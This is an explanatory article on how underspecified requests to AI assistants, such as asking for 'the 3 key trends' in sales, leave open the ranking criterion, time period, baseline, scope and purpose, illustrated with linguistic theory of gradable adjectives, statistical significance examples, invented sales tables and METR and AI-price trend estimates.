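# Underspecified requests to AI assistants: how "significant", the time period and the baseline change what an answer means

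## What a request for three key trends leaves open

An underspecified request leaves out information needed to tell which answer the person wants. People send requests like "Give me the 3 key trends in our sales" to colleagues and, increasingly, to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can work through an attached spreadsheet. Two competent analysts with the same sales data could return different lists and both be right, because the request doesn't say what makes a trend key, what period to cover, what to compare against, which part of the business to examine, or what the answer is for. Anyone who answers has to settle all five questions, and AI assistants often do so without mentioning it.

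### Five open points

Choosing "key" trends requires a criterion for ranking them or counting them as significant. The word doesn't specify one, because "key", like "significant", takes much of its meaning from context. Ranking product lines by absolute change in revenue puts the line that added the most first, while ranking them by percentage change may well put a small line that doubled its revenue there instead. Profit would also be a defensible criterion, as would how long a trend has lasted or whether the company can do anything about it.

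The number three fixes only the length of the list. Which trends make the list depends on how they are ranked, and the request gives no criterion for ranking them. The missing criterion probably matters more because the list is short. A list of twenty would have room for the top trends under several criteria, but a list of three mostly doesn't. An answer that follows the request will also contain three items even if the data hold only one real trend or as many as seven.

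The period is the span of time an answer covers, looking back or ahead. *It's High Time*, a survey by Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) of research on how computers answer questions about time, notes that a system can interpret a word like "recently" only from context. It lists missing or implicit time references among the field's persistent problems. The sales request doesn't include even a vague word like "recently". A product's sales can have grown over the past quarter but shrunk over five years, and a manager drawing up next year's budget may want projected trends.

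The period is easily confused with the baseline, which is what a figure is compared with, such as last year, the plan or the market. An analyst reporting on the third quarter can compare it with the second quarter or with the third quarter of last year. For a seasonal business such as a garden furniture company, one comparison can easily show growth and the other a decline. Sales can also be higher than last year but below plan and growing more slowly than the market.

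The request also leaves open which products, places and customers it covers. "Our sales" could mean the whole company's sales or only those of the region the manager runs. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a medical example of how much an answer can change when the scope is missing, in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* They studied deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. They asked one agent about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug against bleeding, for patients who bleed after tonsil surgery, and then asked the same question without mentioning the surgery. The second answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood from the lungs, and the score on a checklist for the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

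Purpose often settles the other four gaps. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for a picture of a family having breakfast. The request leaves out what the family is eating and what kind of wood the table is. If the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. Likewise, an analyst who knows the purpose of the sales request can fill most of the other gaps. A manager who has to place stock orders needs units per product for the coming season, while one who has to explain a bad quarter to the board needs revenue against plan.

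Wen and colleagues collected some direct evidence of what people leave out. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to a deep research agent and rewrote any question whose answer disappointed them. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and last versions, the last version contained information that the first lacked. The researchers had added scope, which includes the time period, in 45% of those 176 pairs, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences, such as evaluation criteria or a comparison they wanted, in 33%. Purpose has no category of its own. The sample is small, and the participants handed over only conversations in which the first answer had failed, so the percentages describe what failed questions lacked and don't measure how often questions fail.

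### Readings, ambiguity and vagueness

A reading is one complete way of filling in what a request leaves open. One reading of the sales request is to rank the product lines by the change in revenue in euros, over the past twelve months compared with the twelve before, across all countries, for the board's budget meeting, and give the top three. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) uses a similar concept for questions about tables of data. It calls one specific calculation, together with the exact data it runs on, an actionable query interpretation. Its example is "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" Computing an answer requires choosing between mean and median, choosing the years, and deciding what counts as summer.

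If each of the five open points could plausibly be filled in two ways, the sales request would have 32 readings. With three ways each, it would have 243. Many of those readings would produce the same three trends, though, so the differences between them would hardly matter. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) instructs its model to make each interpretation a precise, self-contained rewording of the question, and requires that different interpretations lead to meaningfully different answers.

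Linguists distinguish underspecification from ambiguity and vagueness. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) gives "Don't spend too much" as an example of an underspecified sentence. It leaves out what not to spend, and the listener infers that from the situation. An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. In "he walked to the bank", for example, "bank" could mean a riverbank or a financial institution. A word is vague if there is no sharp boundary between what it covers and what it doesn't. "Tall" is a standard example, because a person of middling height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall.

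Wildenburg and colleagues treat underspecification as broader than ambiguity. They consider every ambiguous sentence underspecified, but they consider "Don't spend too much" underspecified without being ambiguous, because it has a single reading. The definition of "reading" above is broader than theirs and counts each way of filling in the missing detail as a separate reading.

The sales request combines ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification. "Sales" is ambiguous because it can mean money taken or units sold. "Trend" is vague. Two years of steady growth is a trend and one good week isn't, but there is no exact point between them at which growth becomes a trend. The missing baseline is underspecification, because no word in the request refers to it. An analyst can pick a meaning for "sales" and name a baseline, but for "trend" she has to choose a cutoff, and any exact cutoff will be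 a little arbitrary.

Gomm and colleagues argue that people who leave details out of a request rely on the other party to fill them in, and that this is a sensible division of labour. Someone who asks for the highest mountain need not add "in the world", and someone who asks about the relationship between two quantities can leave the choice of statistical measure to the analyst. But "What is the average temperature?" needs a place, since no convention determines which one to use. The sales request is acceptable by their definition, because an analyst can find at least one sensible reading.

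But a person can divide the labour with an assistant only if they know what choices there are to make. A manager who has never thought about the baseline hasn't delegated that choice. Gomm and colleagues cite the information scientist Nicholas Belkin's hypothesis that people cannot state exactly what they need because the need comes from a gap in their knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with Gomm and colleagues' picture of users who leave things out on purpose. In *Stop Asking AI for Answers*, the newsletter writer marekkowal similarly argues that anyone who could specify every statistical detail of a data analysis in advance "probably didn't need the AI to run the analysis".

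### Four ways to respond

The assistants are language models, programs trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train them further to act as assistants, partly on examples of good answers and partly on people's ratings. Raters typically choose the best of two or more answers to the same request, and the training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The raters' preferences can therefore affect how readily a model answers at once instead of asking for clarification. In a conversation, the assistant has the text of the request, any attached files and, in some products, a memory of earlier conversations. It has no information from Monday's meeting, where everyone heard the manager worry about the northern region, unless one of these sources includes it.

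Faced with the sales request, an assistant can do one of four things:

- Answer silently on one reading. "The three key trends are growth in online orders, a decline in the north and higher spending per customer."
- Answer with a stated assumption, a sentence that tells the user which reading the answer adopts. "I ranked trends by their effect on revenue over the past twelve months against the twelve before, and on that basis the top three are online orders, the north and spending per customer."
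- Cover several readings. "By revenue gained the leading trend is garden furniture, by percentage growth it is outdoor lighting, and against the plan it is the shortfall in the north."
- Ask a clarifying question. "Do you want the trends that moved the most money, or the ones that are growing fastest?"

The silent answer and the answer with a stated assumption can contain the same three trends, but only the second shows the user that there was a choice and lets them correct it if it was wrong. Gomm and colleagues want systems to disclose their choices for this reason. Wen and colleagues used broader categories, sorting the responses in their tests by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption, or showed no sign of having recognised a gap. The last was the most common outcome overall for each of the three agents.

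Covering several readings in one answer has limits. The instructions in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* allow at most five interpretations, so an answer to a request with 32 readings still has to leave some out. Covering several readings can also dilute the answer. When Wen and colleagues replaced the name of a particular fungus in a question with "a fungus", one agent spread its answer over two biological systems, and its score against the original question fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

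A clarifying question that settles the criterion still leaves the period and the baseline open, so in practice assistants combine asking with other responses. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, allows any combination of asking, stating assumptions and making an informed guess (OpenAI, 2025). (An August 2026 update dealt mainly with other subjects, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).) For "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant a different Rochester. For "Who's on the roster of the giants?" it should ask which of three teams the user means, or answer for San Francisco if it has a record that the user supports that team. Choosing San Francisco without any evidence counts as a violation. The sales request seems to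 fall between these cases, because an assistant can make a decent guess at the period from the dates in the file but a much worse one at the purpose.

### When the request passes through an employee

The person who types a request is often not the person who wants the answer. Suppose a manager preparing for a meeting writes to an employee, "Give me the 3 key trends in our sales". The employee pastes this into an assistant with the sales file and puts the three trends it returns on a slide. The manager then presents the slide. Both have accepted an interpretation of the request that quite possibly neither chose on purpose.

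The assistant could have asked the employee whether to rank by revenue or by growth rate. Developers can use training and instructions to directly influence whether an assistant asks such questions. The employee may not know the answer, and will then either guess what the manager wants or find out.

The employee could have asked the manager whether to compare with last year or with the plan. Someone who builds the table by hand has to face this choice, because she must pick a column to subtract. A good analyst goes back and asks at that point; marekkowal gives "Are we looking at this quarterly or year-over-year?" as an example. An employee who is given a finished list may never face the choice. The assistant can't ask the manager, who isn't in the conversation, but a well-placed clarifying question might prompt the employee to ask.

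If the list had taken three days to produce, the manager might have wondered in the meantime what she was going to do with it. Before typing the request, the employee might also have wondered what the manager wanted. The software company Observable recommends this kind of self-questioning in a blog post, *role of inquiry in ai data analysis*. It advises people to check, before an analysis, whether they would notice if the data proved them wrong, whether an unexpected answer would change anything, and whether everyone who reads the result can agree on what its key terms mean. This is a vendor's advice and not a finding, but anyone checking the key terms would see straight away that "key" needs defining.

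Researchers can observe some of these omissions more easily than others. A conversation log shows whether the assistant asked the employee anything, and an email thread may show whether the employee went back to the manager, but there is no record of a question that someone failed to ask herself. Even if the assistant states its assumptions, the manager may not see them, because the employee can copy the three trends onto the slide and leave out the sentence about how the assistant ranked them.

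## What theories of language say about "key", "significant" and "recent"

Linguists class "significant" as a gradable adjective, like "tall" and "expensive". Things can be significant to different degrees, so people can say "more significant" and "very significant". "Very key" sounds less natural, but in "the 3 key trends", "key" means something like "most important", so most of what linguists have learned about gradable adjectives also applies to it.

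### How a comparison class sets a threshold

One standard account treats a gradable adjective as a relation between a thing and a degree on a scale. The linguist Christopher Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, explains it with "tall", which relates a person to a height. "Six feet tall" names the height, and "taller than Lee" takes it from Lee. "Kim is tall" supplies no height at all, so the listener has to get one from the context. The same goes for "significant":

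"x is significant" is true when μ(x) ≥ θ(C)

Here μ(x) is x's position on the scale, C is the comparison class (the group against which the listener judges x), and θ(C) is the threshold for that class.

Suppose revenue from outdoor lighting rose 8% from last year. The 8% is measured against a baseline, last year's revenue, but whether it is a lot depends on the comparison class. If the company's other product lines changed by between −2% and 4%, 8% stands out. If outdoor lighting grew by 15% to 20% in each of the previous five years, 8% isn't significant growth, though it may well be a significant slowdown.

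Linguists disagree about how the comparison class sets the threshold for "significant". Kennedy argues that using the average would make the word too precise. If average growth is 2%, people readily accept that a product line at 2.0% reaches the average and one at 1.9% doesn't. But hardly anyone would call 8% growth significant and refuse the word for 7.9%. Anyone who keeps extending the word to growth 0.1 points lower will, after eighty steps, call zero growth significant. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, usually illustrated with a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time. To allow for this vagueness, some linguists use a less precise condition than the average. They require the degree to be "noteworthy" or, in Kennedy's own proposal, to "stand out".

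In *Shifting sands*, the philosopher Delia Graff Fara (2000) analyses "expensive" as costing significantly more than the norm, where what counts as a significant difference depends on our interests. Applied to "significant" itself, this analysis is circular because it uses the word it is meant to explain, but the appeal to interests still helps explain the sales case. Two managers can both compare lighting with the other product lines and still disagree about whether the 8% is significant. The manager who orders stock may need an extra container because of it, while the one who writes the annual report may see no reason to mention it. So the purpose of a request affects the threshold too, even when everyone agrees on the scale and the comparison class.

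Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman built a mathematical model of how a listener might work out the threshold for a word like "long". As Kennedy describes it, the listener assumes that speakers choose informative words. If "long" were true of 75% of nails, the listener would learn very little from hearing a nail called long. If it were true of only 1%, the claim would be implausibly strong. The listener therefore settles on thresholds in between.

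A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a speaker either calls a change in sales significant or doesn't comment on it, and the listener starts out with no view about the threshold. Let s be the share of changes in the comparison class that reach a given threshold. The probability the listener gives to that threshold, after hearing "significant", is then proportional to

s · w / (1 + w), where w = (e^(−c) / s)^α

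The number c is the effort of saying the word, and α measures how strongly the speaker prefers informative statements. The factor s is larger for low thresholds, because more changes reach them, while w / (1 + w) is larger for high ones, because a word that applies to few changes gives the listener more information. With c = 2 and α = 4, a threshold that 10% of changes reach is about eight times as probable as one that 1% reach, and nearly a hundred times as probable as one that 75% reach.

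If growth across the product lines is normally distributed around 2%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the top tenth starts at about 7% and includes lighting, at 8%. If the average is 17%, the top tenth starts at about 22%, well above lighting's growth. The exact figures depend on c and α. With c = 1, about 28% of changes reach the most probable threshold, which is roughly 4% growth when the average is 2%. The model spreads probability over a range of thresholds instead of setting a single cutoff, which is a reasonable way to represent a vague word.

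### Several scales for "key"

"Key" has several scales, among them euros gained, percentage growth, profit and how long the trend has lasted, while "tall" has only height. Kennedy calls adjectives with several scales multidimensional and gives the example of "healthy", which depends on blood pressure, body temperature, weight and more.

Comparisons on a single scale are precise even when the adjective is vague. Once someone has measured two people, there is no doubt about which is taller. In the sales request, "the 3 key trends" calls for a ranking. Once the analyst has chosen to rank by euros gained, she can take the top three without deciding how many euros make a trend significant. She would have to decide that if the request were "List the significant trends". Specifying three trends therefore mostly removes the need for a threshold, but the analyst must still choose a scale.

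An analyst who wants to respect several scales at once can run into worse trouble. Kennedy reports an argument by the linguist Timothy Grinsell, who compares multidimensional adjectives to elections. Each scale acts like a voter with its own ranking, and someone has to combine the rankings into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing so can satisfy a few reasonable conditions and always produce a consistent order. Take three product lines, ranked on three scales:

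| Rank | Euros gained | Percentage growth | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Garden furniture | Outdoor lighting | Tools |
| 2 | Outdoor lighting | Tools | Garden furniture |
| 3 | Tools | Garden furniture | Outdoor lighting |

Garden furniture beats outdoor lighting on two of the three scales (euros and years). Outdoor lighting beats tools on two (euros and percentage), and tools beat garden furniture on two (percentage and years). If the majority of scales decides which product line is more key, each line beats one of the others and loses to the other, so none is the most key. The analyst can still rank them by giving each scale a weight and adding up the scores, but the request doesn't supply the weights either.

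Grinsell goes further and tries to explain vagueness in general this way. Kennedy doubts that this works, because "tall" is vague even though it has only one scale. His objection doesn't affect the point about "key", which has several scales.

Some adjectives depend much less on context. "Straight", "empty" and "bent" have scales with natural endpoints, and Kennedy calls them absolute adjectives. A rod is bent if it has any bend at all, so a listener doesn't need a comparison class to know where the cutoff is. Some business questions also have natural cutoffs, such as zero stock for "Which products sold out?" and zero growth for "Which product lines grew?", although both still need a time period. If a manager can phrase her question this way, the analyst has fewer thresholds to choose.

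### The moving threshold of "recent"

"Recent" has a scale too, namely the time since something happened. Here the threshold is an upper limit:

"x is recent" is true when now − t(x) ≤ θ(C)

where t(x) is the time at which x happened. A recent volcanic eruption may be centuries old to a geologist, while a recent price change at a supermarket is probably a matter of days or weeks. A company that sells garden furniture mostly in spring might reasonably count the whole of last season as recent even in December, because nothing much has happened since.

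The formula also depends on "now". If the analyst takes "recent" to mean the last three months, a request for recent sales covers December to February when she gets it on 1 March, and March to May when she gets it on 1 June. Someone who reuses the wording will get a different period each time. That's often what they want, but it can make two reports hard to compare.

"Recent trends" is also ambiguous in a way that setting a threshold for "recent" doesn't resolve. It can mean trends that started recently or trends that appear in recent figures. If online orders have grown steadily for five years, including last month, that growth is a recent trend only in the second sense.

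### Everyday and statistical significance

In everyday use, "significant" means large or important enough to matter, but in statistics it means that the data would be surprising if only chance were at work. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's position on the p-value, the usual measure of this. The statement, as quoted in CrossFit's *The ASA Statement on P-Values* (2020), defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

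Both the everyday and the statistical senses of "significant" mean past a threshold on a scale. In statistics, the scale measures how badly the data fit a statistical model, and convention sets the threshold in advance, so the technical word has a sharp boundary that the everyday word lacks.

The two meanings can easily give opposite verdicts. Suppose a web shop shows two versions of a page to equal groups of visitors and compares conversion, the share of visitors who buy something. With n visitors in each group, conversion rates p₁ and p₂, and p as the average of the two rates, the standard test calculates

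z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value under 0.05. Here are two cases:

| Visitors per group | Conversion rates | Extra orders | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 5.00% and 5.05% | 2,500 | 3.6 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 5% and 6% | 10 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The difference of 0.05 percentage points is statistically significant, but the difference of a full point, twenty times as large, isn't, because its sample was much smaller. In the large test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.08 points, so the shop can be fairly sure that the new page sells a little better. In the small test, it runs from about −1 to +3 points, so the new page might be worse or much better. With 4,000 visitors in each group instead of 1,000, the difference between 5% and 6% would just have been statistically significant.

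A shop manager might well care more about the small test. If its one-point difference is real, it would bring in 50,000 extra orders for every 5 million visitors, compared with 2,500 for the other change. Here, "not significant" in the statistical sense is a reason to collect more data, and a manager who takes it to mean "not important" may drop the better idea. Scientists can be confused about this too. An article in the ASA's magazine lists the role of sample size among the problems that statisticians had long understood but many scientists were only beginning to understand.

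A company's sales ledger usually contains every order, so the statement that revenue rose by 8% involves no sampling. To calculate a p-value for that rise, an analyst has to choose a model of how much revenue would have varied by chance from year to year. If an assistant says only that a sales trend "is significant", the reader can't tell whether it ran such a test or just found the trend large.

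### "Strong" in people and in a language model

Researchers can measure the threshold at which people start to apply a word and compare it with a language model's. Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023) did this for "strong" in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*. They described an imaginary game of tug-of-war in which players' strength averages 50, with a standard deviation of 20. Then they gave 29 people statements such as "Jack is strong" or "Jack is very strong" and asked them to mark the threshold on a slider from 0 to 100.

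The model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, built for writing computer code. The researchers gave it the rules of the game as a short program and calculated the probability it assigned to each of eleven translations of the sentence, from "Jack's strength is above 0" to "Jack's strength is above 100" in steps of ten. This gave them a distribution over thresholds to compare with the distribution of people's answers.

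The model's results were similar to people's judgments for every description of strength without a negation, but for only half of those with one, such as "not weak". For sentences about weakness, they matched only on the control sentence, "Jack has at most average strength". The model tended to set the threshold for weakness too high, so it would have classified some players as weak when people wouldn't.

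The model handled comparison classes much better. In another experiment, with 30 different people, Lipkin and colleagues added beginner, intermediate and professional leagues with average strengths of 30, 50 and 70. The model's thresholds matched people's for 17 of 18 sentences. It also handled "novice", a word the program didn't contain, and most of the indirect descriptions, such as "someone new to the game".

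The results are encouraging for the formula, since the model moved the threshold with the class much as people do. They are less informative about sales requests, because the researchers told the model which scale to use and how strength was distributed, and the sentences named the league. An assistant with a sales file can calculate the distribution, but it still has to choose the scale and the comparison class. "Similar" was also a fairly lenient criterion. It meant that the two distributions were closer than they would be after random shuffling, and the researchers had used people's answers to the other sentences to adjust how sharply peaked the model's distribution was. The model is also several generations old, so the assistants of 2026 may not share its trouble with "weak".

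Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) tested related knowledge in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* by asking GPT-4 and other models to complete phrases like "warm, if not ...", where a word from the same scale, such as "hot", is a good answer. GPT-4's five suggestions included a word from the right scale in 27% to 54% of cases, depending on the word list. A simple count of phrases in Google's Ngram corpus achieved 8% to 37%. Larger models weren't always better in the study.

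*Not wacky vs. definitely wacky* (Lorge and Pierrehumbert, 2023) tested older models on adverbs such as "sometimes" and "often". The best model ordered pairs of adverbs correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both studies are about which words are stronger than others, but a model can correctly rank "dramatic" above "significant" and still call 3% growth "significant" when its user would reserve the word for growth of at least 10%.

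### What a speaker can leave out

People normally leave things out in conversation. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative and proposed maxims that speakers follow. Gomm and colleagues paraphrase his maxim of quantity as giving sufficient but not excessive information. A manager who defined every term in the sales request would break this maxim, and so would one who just wrote "trends?". The maxim also applies to answers. An assistant that listed dozens of readings of the request would tell the manager far more than she needs.

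Listeners can also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In an example from Lin and colleagues, someone who hears "It is likely to rain" may conclude that rain isn't certain, because the speaker could have said "certain" and didn't. In the same way, an analyst might take the missing baseline in the sales request to mean that the usual one will do. But this reasoning only works if the speaker considered the alternative. Someone who says "likely" knows the word "certain", whereas someone who asks for three key trends may never have thought about baselines, in which case the analyst can't infer from the omission which baseline that person would prefer.

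Gomm and colleagues base their account of data questions on Grice. They call filling in the details of a request "grounding" and distinguish three ways it happens. The user can supply a detail, either explicitly ("Apple Inc.") or through context ("past 20 years", which is definite for anyone who knows the current year). A near-universal convention can also supply it, as with the highest mountain. In what they call "selective grounding", the user deliberately lets the system choose among well-defined, reasonable options, such as different statistical measures.

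Gomm and colleagues call a request cooperative if the user, convention and the system together lead to at least one valid reading. It is unambiguous if the user and convention settle everything, which was true of only a small fraction of the questions in the 15 datasets they examined. Otherwise the system has to choose, and Gomm and colleagues call such underspecification "a feature, not a problem".

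In the sales request, the user specifies the number three and the file, and convention settles little of the rest. Everyone at a company may know that "growth" there always means growth against plan, but that is an office habit, not a near-universal convention. The case fits the framework awkwardly because the manager believes convention has settled the baseline, while the assistant sees an open choice. The criterion and the period are also open, so the framework implies that the manager deliberately left them to the assistant.

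That last step is doubtful, because Gomm and colleagues define a cooperative request by its content but selective grounding by what the user intends. An assistant can receive the same words from a manager who doesn't mind whether it ranks by euros or by percentage, from one who thinks the choice is obvious, and from one who doesn't know there is a difference. All three requests count as cooperative because they have valid readings, but only the first manager has delegated the choice.

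Gomm and colleagues do allow for mistaken users, who may misunderstand the context or what a system can do and then say too little. But they use this to explain requests that have no valid reading, like the one for an average temperature. The sales request is harder to catch because it has many valid readings, so an assistant can answer it without any visible problem.

One way to tell whether a person delegated a choice or forgot to specify it is to ask how they would react to the other options. Someone who has left the choice of correlation measure to an analyst will accept either of the usual ones. A manager who would object to seeing trends ranked by percentage had not left the ranking open, even if her request didn't specify one. By this test, the researchers who rewrote disappointing questions for Wen and colleagues had often not delegated the details they first left out. People may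 still be happy with an assistant's choices on questions they don't rewrite.

The best defence of the framework is that its advice to disclose choices doesn't depend on what users intend. The disclosure takes only a few seconds to read for a manager who deliberately left the baseline to the assistant, and it shows a manager who had never thought about the baseline that there was a choice to make. Disclosure is therefore sensible even if Gomm and colleagues overestimate how deliberate most omissions are.

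If the assistant writes only "I compared with the previous twelve months", the manager learns which baseline it used but not that a comparison with the plan would have put a different trend first, so she has little reason to object. If it writes "I compared with the previous twelve months; against the plan, the shortfall in the north would come first", she can also see why the choice of baseline matters. To write this, the assistant has to work out the answer under more than one interpretation of her request.

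## How the criterion, the period and the baseline change the answer: calculations on the same data

When the data fit in a small table, working out the answer under several readings takes only a few subtractions and divisions. This table gives the revenue of an invented company with six product lines, in millions of dollars:

| Product line | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 | Change over one year | Change over five years |
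|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 400 | 420 | +20 (+5%) | +120 (+40%) |
| B | 250 | 160 | 150 | −10 (−6%) | −100 (−40%) |
| C | 80 | 120 | 150 | +30 (+25%) | +70 (+88%) |
| D | 2 | 4 | 12 | +8 (+200%) | +10 (+500%) |
| E | 60 | 90 | 65 | −25 (−28%) | +5 (+8%) |
| F | 10 | 15 | 24 | +9 (+60%) | +14 (+140%) |

### Four lists of three

Suppose a manager asks for the three key trends in these sales, and the analyst takes "key" to mean the largest changes, up or down. She still has to choose between dollars and percentages, and between one year and five. Each combination gives a different list, shown here with the largest change first:

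| Criterion | Over one year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Change in dollars | C, E, A | A, B, C |
| Percentage change | D, F, E | D, F, C |

Every product line appears on at least one of the four lists, but none appears on all of them. The lists also differ in how much of the business they cover. A, B and C brought in 88% of the company's revenue in 2026, while D, F and E brought in 12%. A manager who gets the one-year percentages won't read anything about A, which accounts for half of the company's sales.

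Percentages favour lines that start small. D had revenue of $4 million in 2025, a hundredth of A's, and tripled it by adding $8 million. A would have had to add $800 million to do the same. Percentages can still be the right criterion, for example if the manager wants to find a product to expand, such as D, while it is small. But a single $8 million order could explain all of D's growth, and the same order would have raised A's revenue by only 2%.

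The period can change the direction of a trend as well as its size. Line E's revenue fell by 28% over one year but rose by 8% over five, because it grew from $60 million to $90 million and then lost most of that gain. E had the largest fall of any line in 2026, but it comes last in both five-year rankings.

The analyst also chose to count falls as well as rises. If the manager only wants to hear about growth, the one-year dollar list becomes C, A and F. "Trend" could also mean a change of pace. From 2021 to 2025, A grew by an average of 7.5% a year, C grew by 10.7% and B shrank by 10.6%. In 2026, A's growth slowed to 5%, C's more than doubled to 25%, and B's decline eased to 6%. By this measure, A is slightly bad news and B slightly good news, the reverse of what the five-year changes suggest.

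An invented table can show that different readings of a request can give different answers, but not how often this happens in real companies. If all six lines had started at the same size, dollar growth and percentage growth would rank them identically. If each line grew at its own constant rate, the percentage ranking would be the same over one year as over five. Most companies have large and small product lines that grow unevenly, so some disagreement seems likely, though one line could still come first on every measure.

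### The market as a baseline

All of these changes use the company's own past as the baseline. Suppose the baseline is instead the market for each line, and that each market grew by 10% in 2026. Despite growing 5%, A would have lost about 4.5% of its market share, since 1.05 / 1.10 ≈ 0.955. It would have needed revenue of $440 million to keep its share.

On this comparison, A is $20 million short, B is $26 million short and E is $34 million short. C is $18 million ahead, and D and F are each about $8 million ahead. The three largest gaps are E, B and A, all shortfalls. In the comparison with last year, the three largest changes were C, E and A, and two of them were gains. Both lists cover the same twelve months and are measured in dollars.

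An analyst who has only a company's sales file can compare sales with last year's, but not with the growth of the market, because the file doesn't contain that figure. Last year can therefore easily become the default baseline, although a manager who wants to know whether the company is doing well may need the comparison with the market.

### Periods that look ahead

For an investment, the period covers future years. A machine that costs $100,000 and saves $15,000 a year will save $75,000 over five years, so the company loses $25,000. Over ten years it saves $150,000, for a gain of $50,000. The machine pays for itself after six years and eight months, so it looks like a bad purchase over any shorter period.

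These sums treat a dollar saved in ten years as worth a dollar today. Companies usually discount later savings, because they could have invested the money elsewhere in the meantime. If the savings arrive at the end of each year, the value of the purchase over n years at a discount rate r is

V = −100 + 15/(1 + r) + 15/(1 + r)² + … + 15/(1 + r)ⁿ

At a discount rate of 5%, the machine loses 35 over five years but gains 16 over ten. At 10%, it loses 8 even over ten years. The period and the discount rate can each reverse the answer, so someone who asks only whether the machine is worth buying has left out at least two things needed to answer.

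The facts usually narrow down the period more here than in the sales case. If the machine will last ten years and the company will need it throughout, a five-year calculation leaves out half the savings. Five years would be the right period if the company planned to close the factory then, but the calculation should then include the machine's resale value.

### AI ability since 2019, 2023 and 2024

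Published trends can depend on the start date just as much. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Its main figure, which it calls the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated how long this figure takes to double. It fitted the trend from three start dates, and the table compares the results with those from its older set of tasks:

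| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Implied growth per year | Doubling time on the older tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 195.8 days |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 165.3 days |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 108.9 days |

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was 320 minutes. Extending each of the three trends for one year from that estimate gives about 19, 37 and 93 hours. Someone who asks how fast AI is improving could get any of these figures from METR's data.

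The forum post *METR Time Horizons* summarises the new pace as tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold. Tenfold growth corresponds to a doubling time of about 110 days, between METR's results from 2023 and from 2024. The post also notes that METR's earlier suggestion of a speed-up since 2024 rested on only six data points.

Starting the trend later leaves fewer models to fit, which makes it less certain, but starting it earlier includes models that may have little to do with the current pace. METR couldn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so its trend from 2019 uses their old results. The best trend for a forecast depends on whether the faster pace will last. The forum post predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A reader who agrees has a reason to prefer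 a longer period.

METR corrected an error in these estimates on 3 March 2026. A term in its statistical model had made the fitted curves too shallow, as *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains. The correction lowered the 50% figures of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, which makes the recent trend slightly slower. If the reduction had grown evenly from zero to 20% over two years, a doubling time of 88.6 days would become about 92 days, still much shorter than 196.5.

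Other choices matter more for individual models. After the correction, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was just under 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published reduces it to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Changing the criterion from success in 50% of attempts to success in 80% lowers the model's figure to somewhat over an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its latest measurements, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so extending the trend to newer models is difficult whatever the start date.

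### AI prices over different months

The choice of time window can even change whether AI prices appear to rise or fall. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates how the price of using AI models has changed after adjusting for their quality. Providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. But reasoning models produce many tokens before they answer, so a buyer may care more about the price of a completed task. Converted from logarithms to percentages, Zhu's estimates show that price rising by about 120% a year with a 7-month window and falling by 38% a year with a 13-month window.

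The window is the number of months of data in each regression. Zhu moves it forward one month at a time and joins the results into a price index. A longer window needs more months of data for its first result, so the 7-month series runs from September 2025 to July 2026 and the 13-month series only from March to July 2026. The two estimates therefore differ in the months they cover as well as in the method.

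Both estimates are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the price. For the 7-month series, the 95% interval runs from a 15% fall to a nearly sixfold rise. For the 13-month series, it runs from a 77% fall to an 86% rise. One reason for this uncertainty is that the number of tokens each model uses per task was available only from July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply it to all earlier months. The first version of the paper reported that the price per task had stopped falling, but the revised version withdraws this claim.

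The evidence that the price per token fell is stronger, though the rate of decline still depends on the months chosen. The price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Starting one month later makes that 35%, and adding August 2026 makes it 52%. Over the last seven months of the series, the price didn't fall. The criterion matters more than the period here. An index that follows the price of each existing model, and so misses the arrival of better models at similar prices, falls by only about 7% a year.

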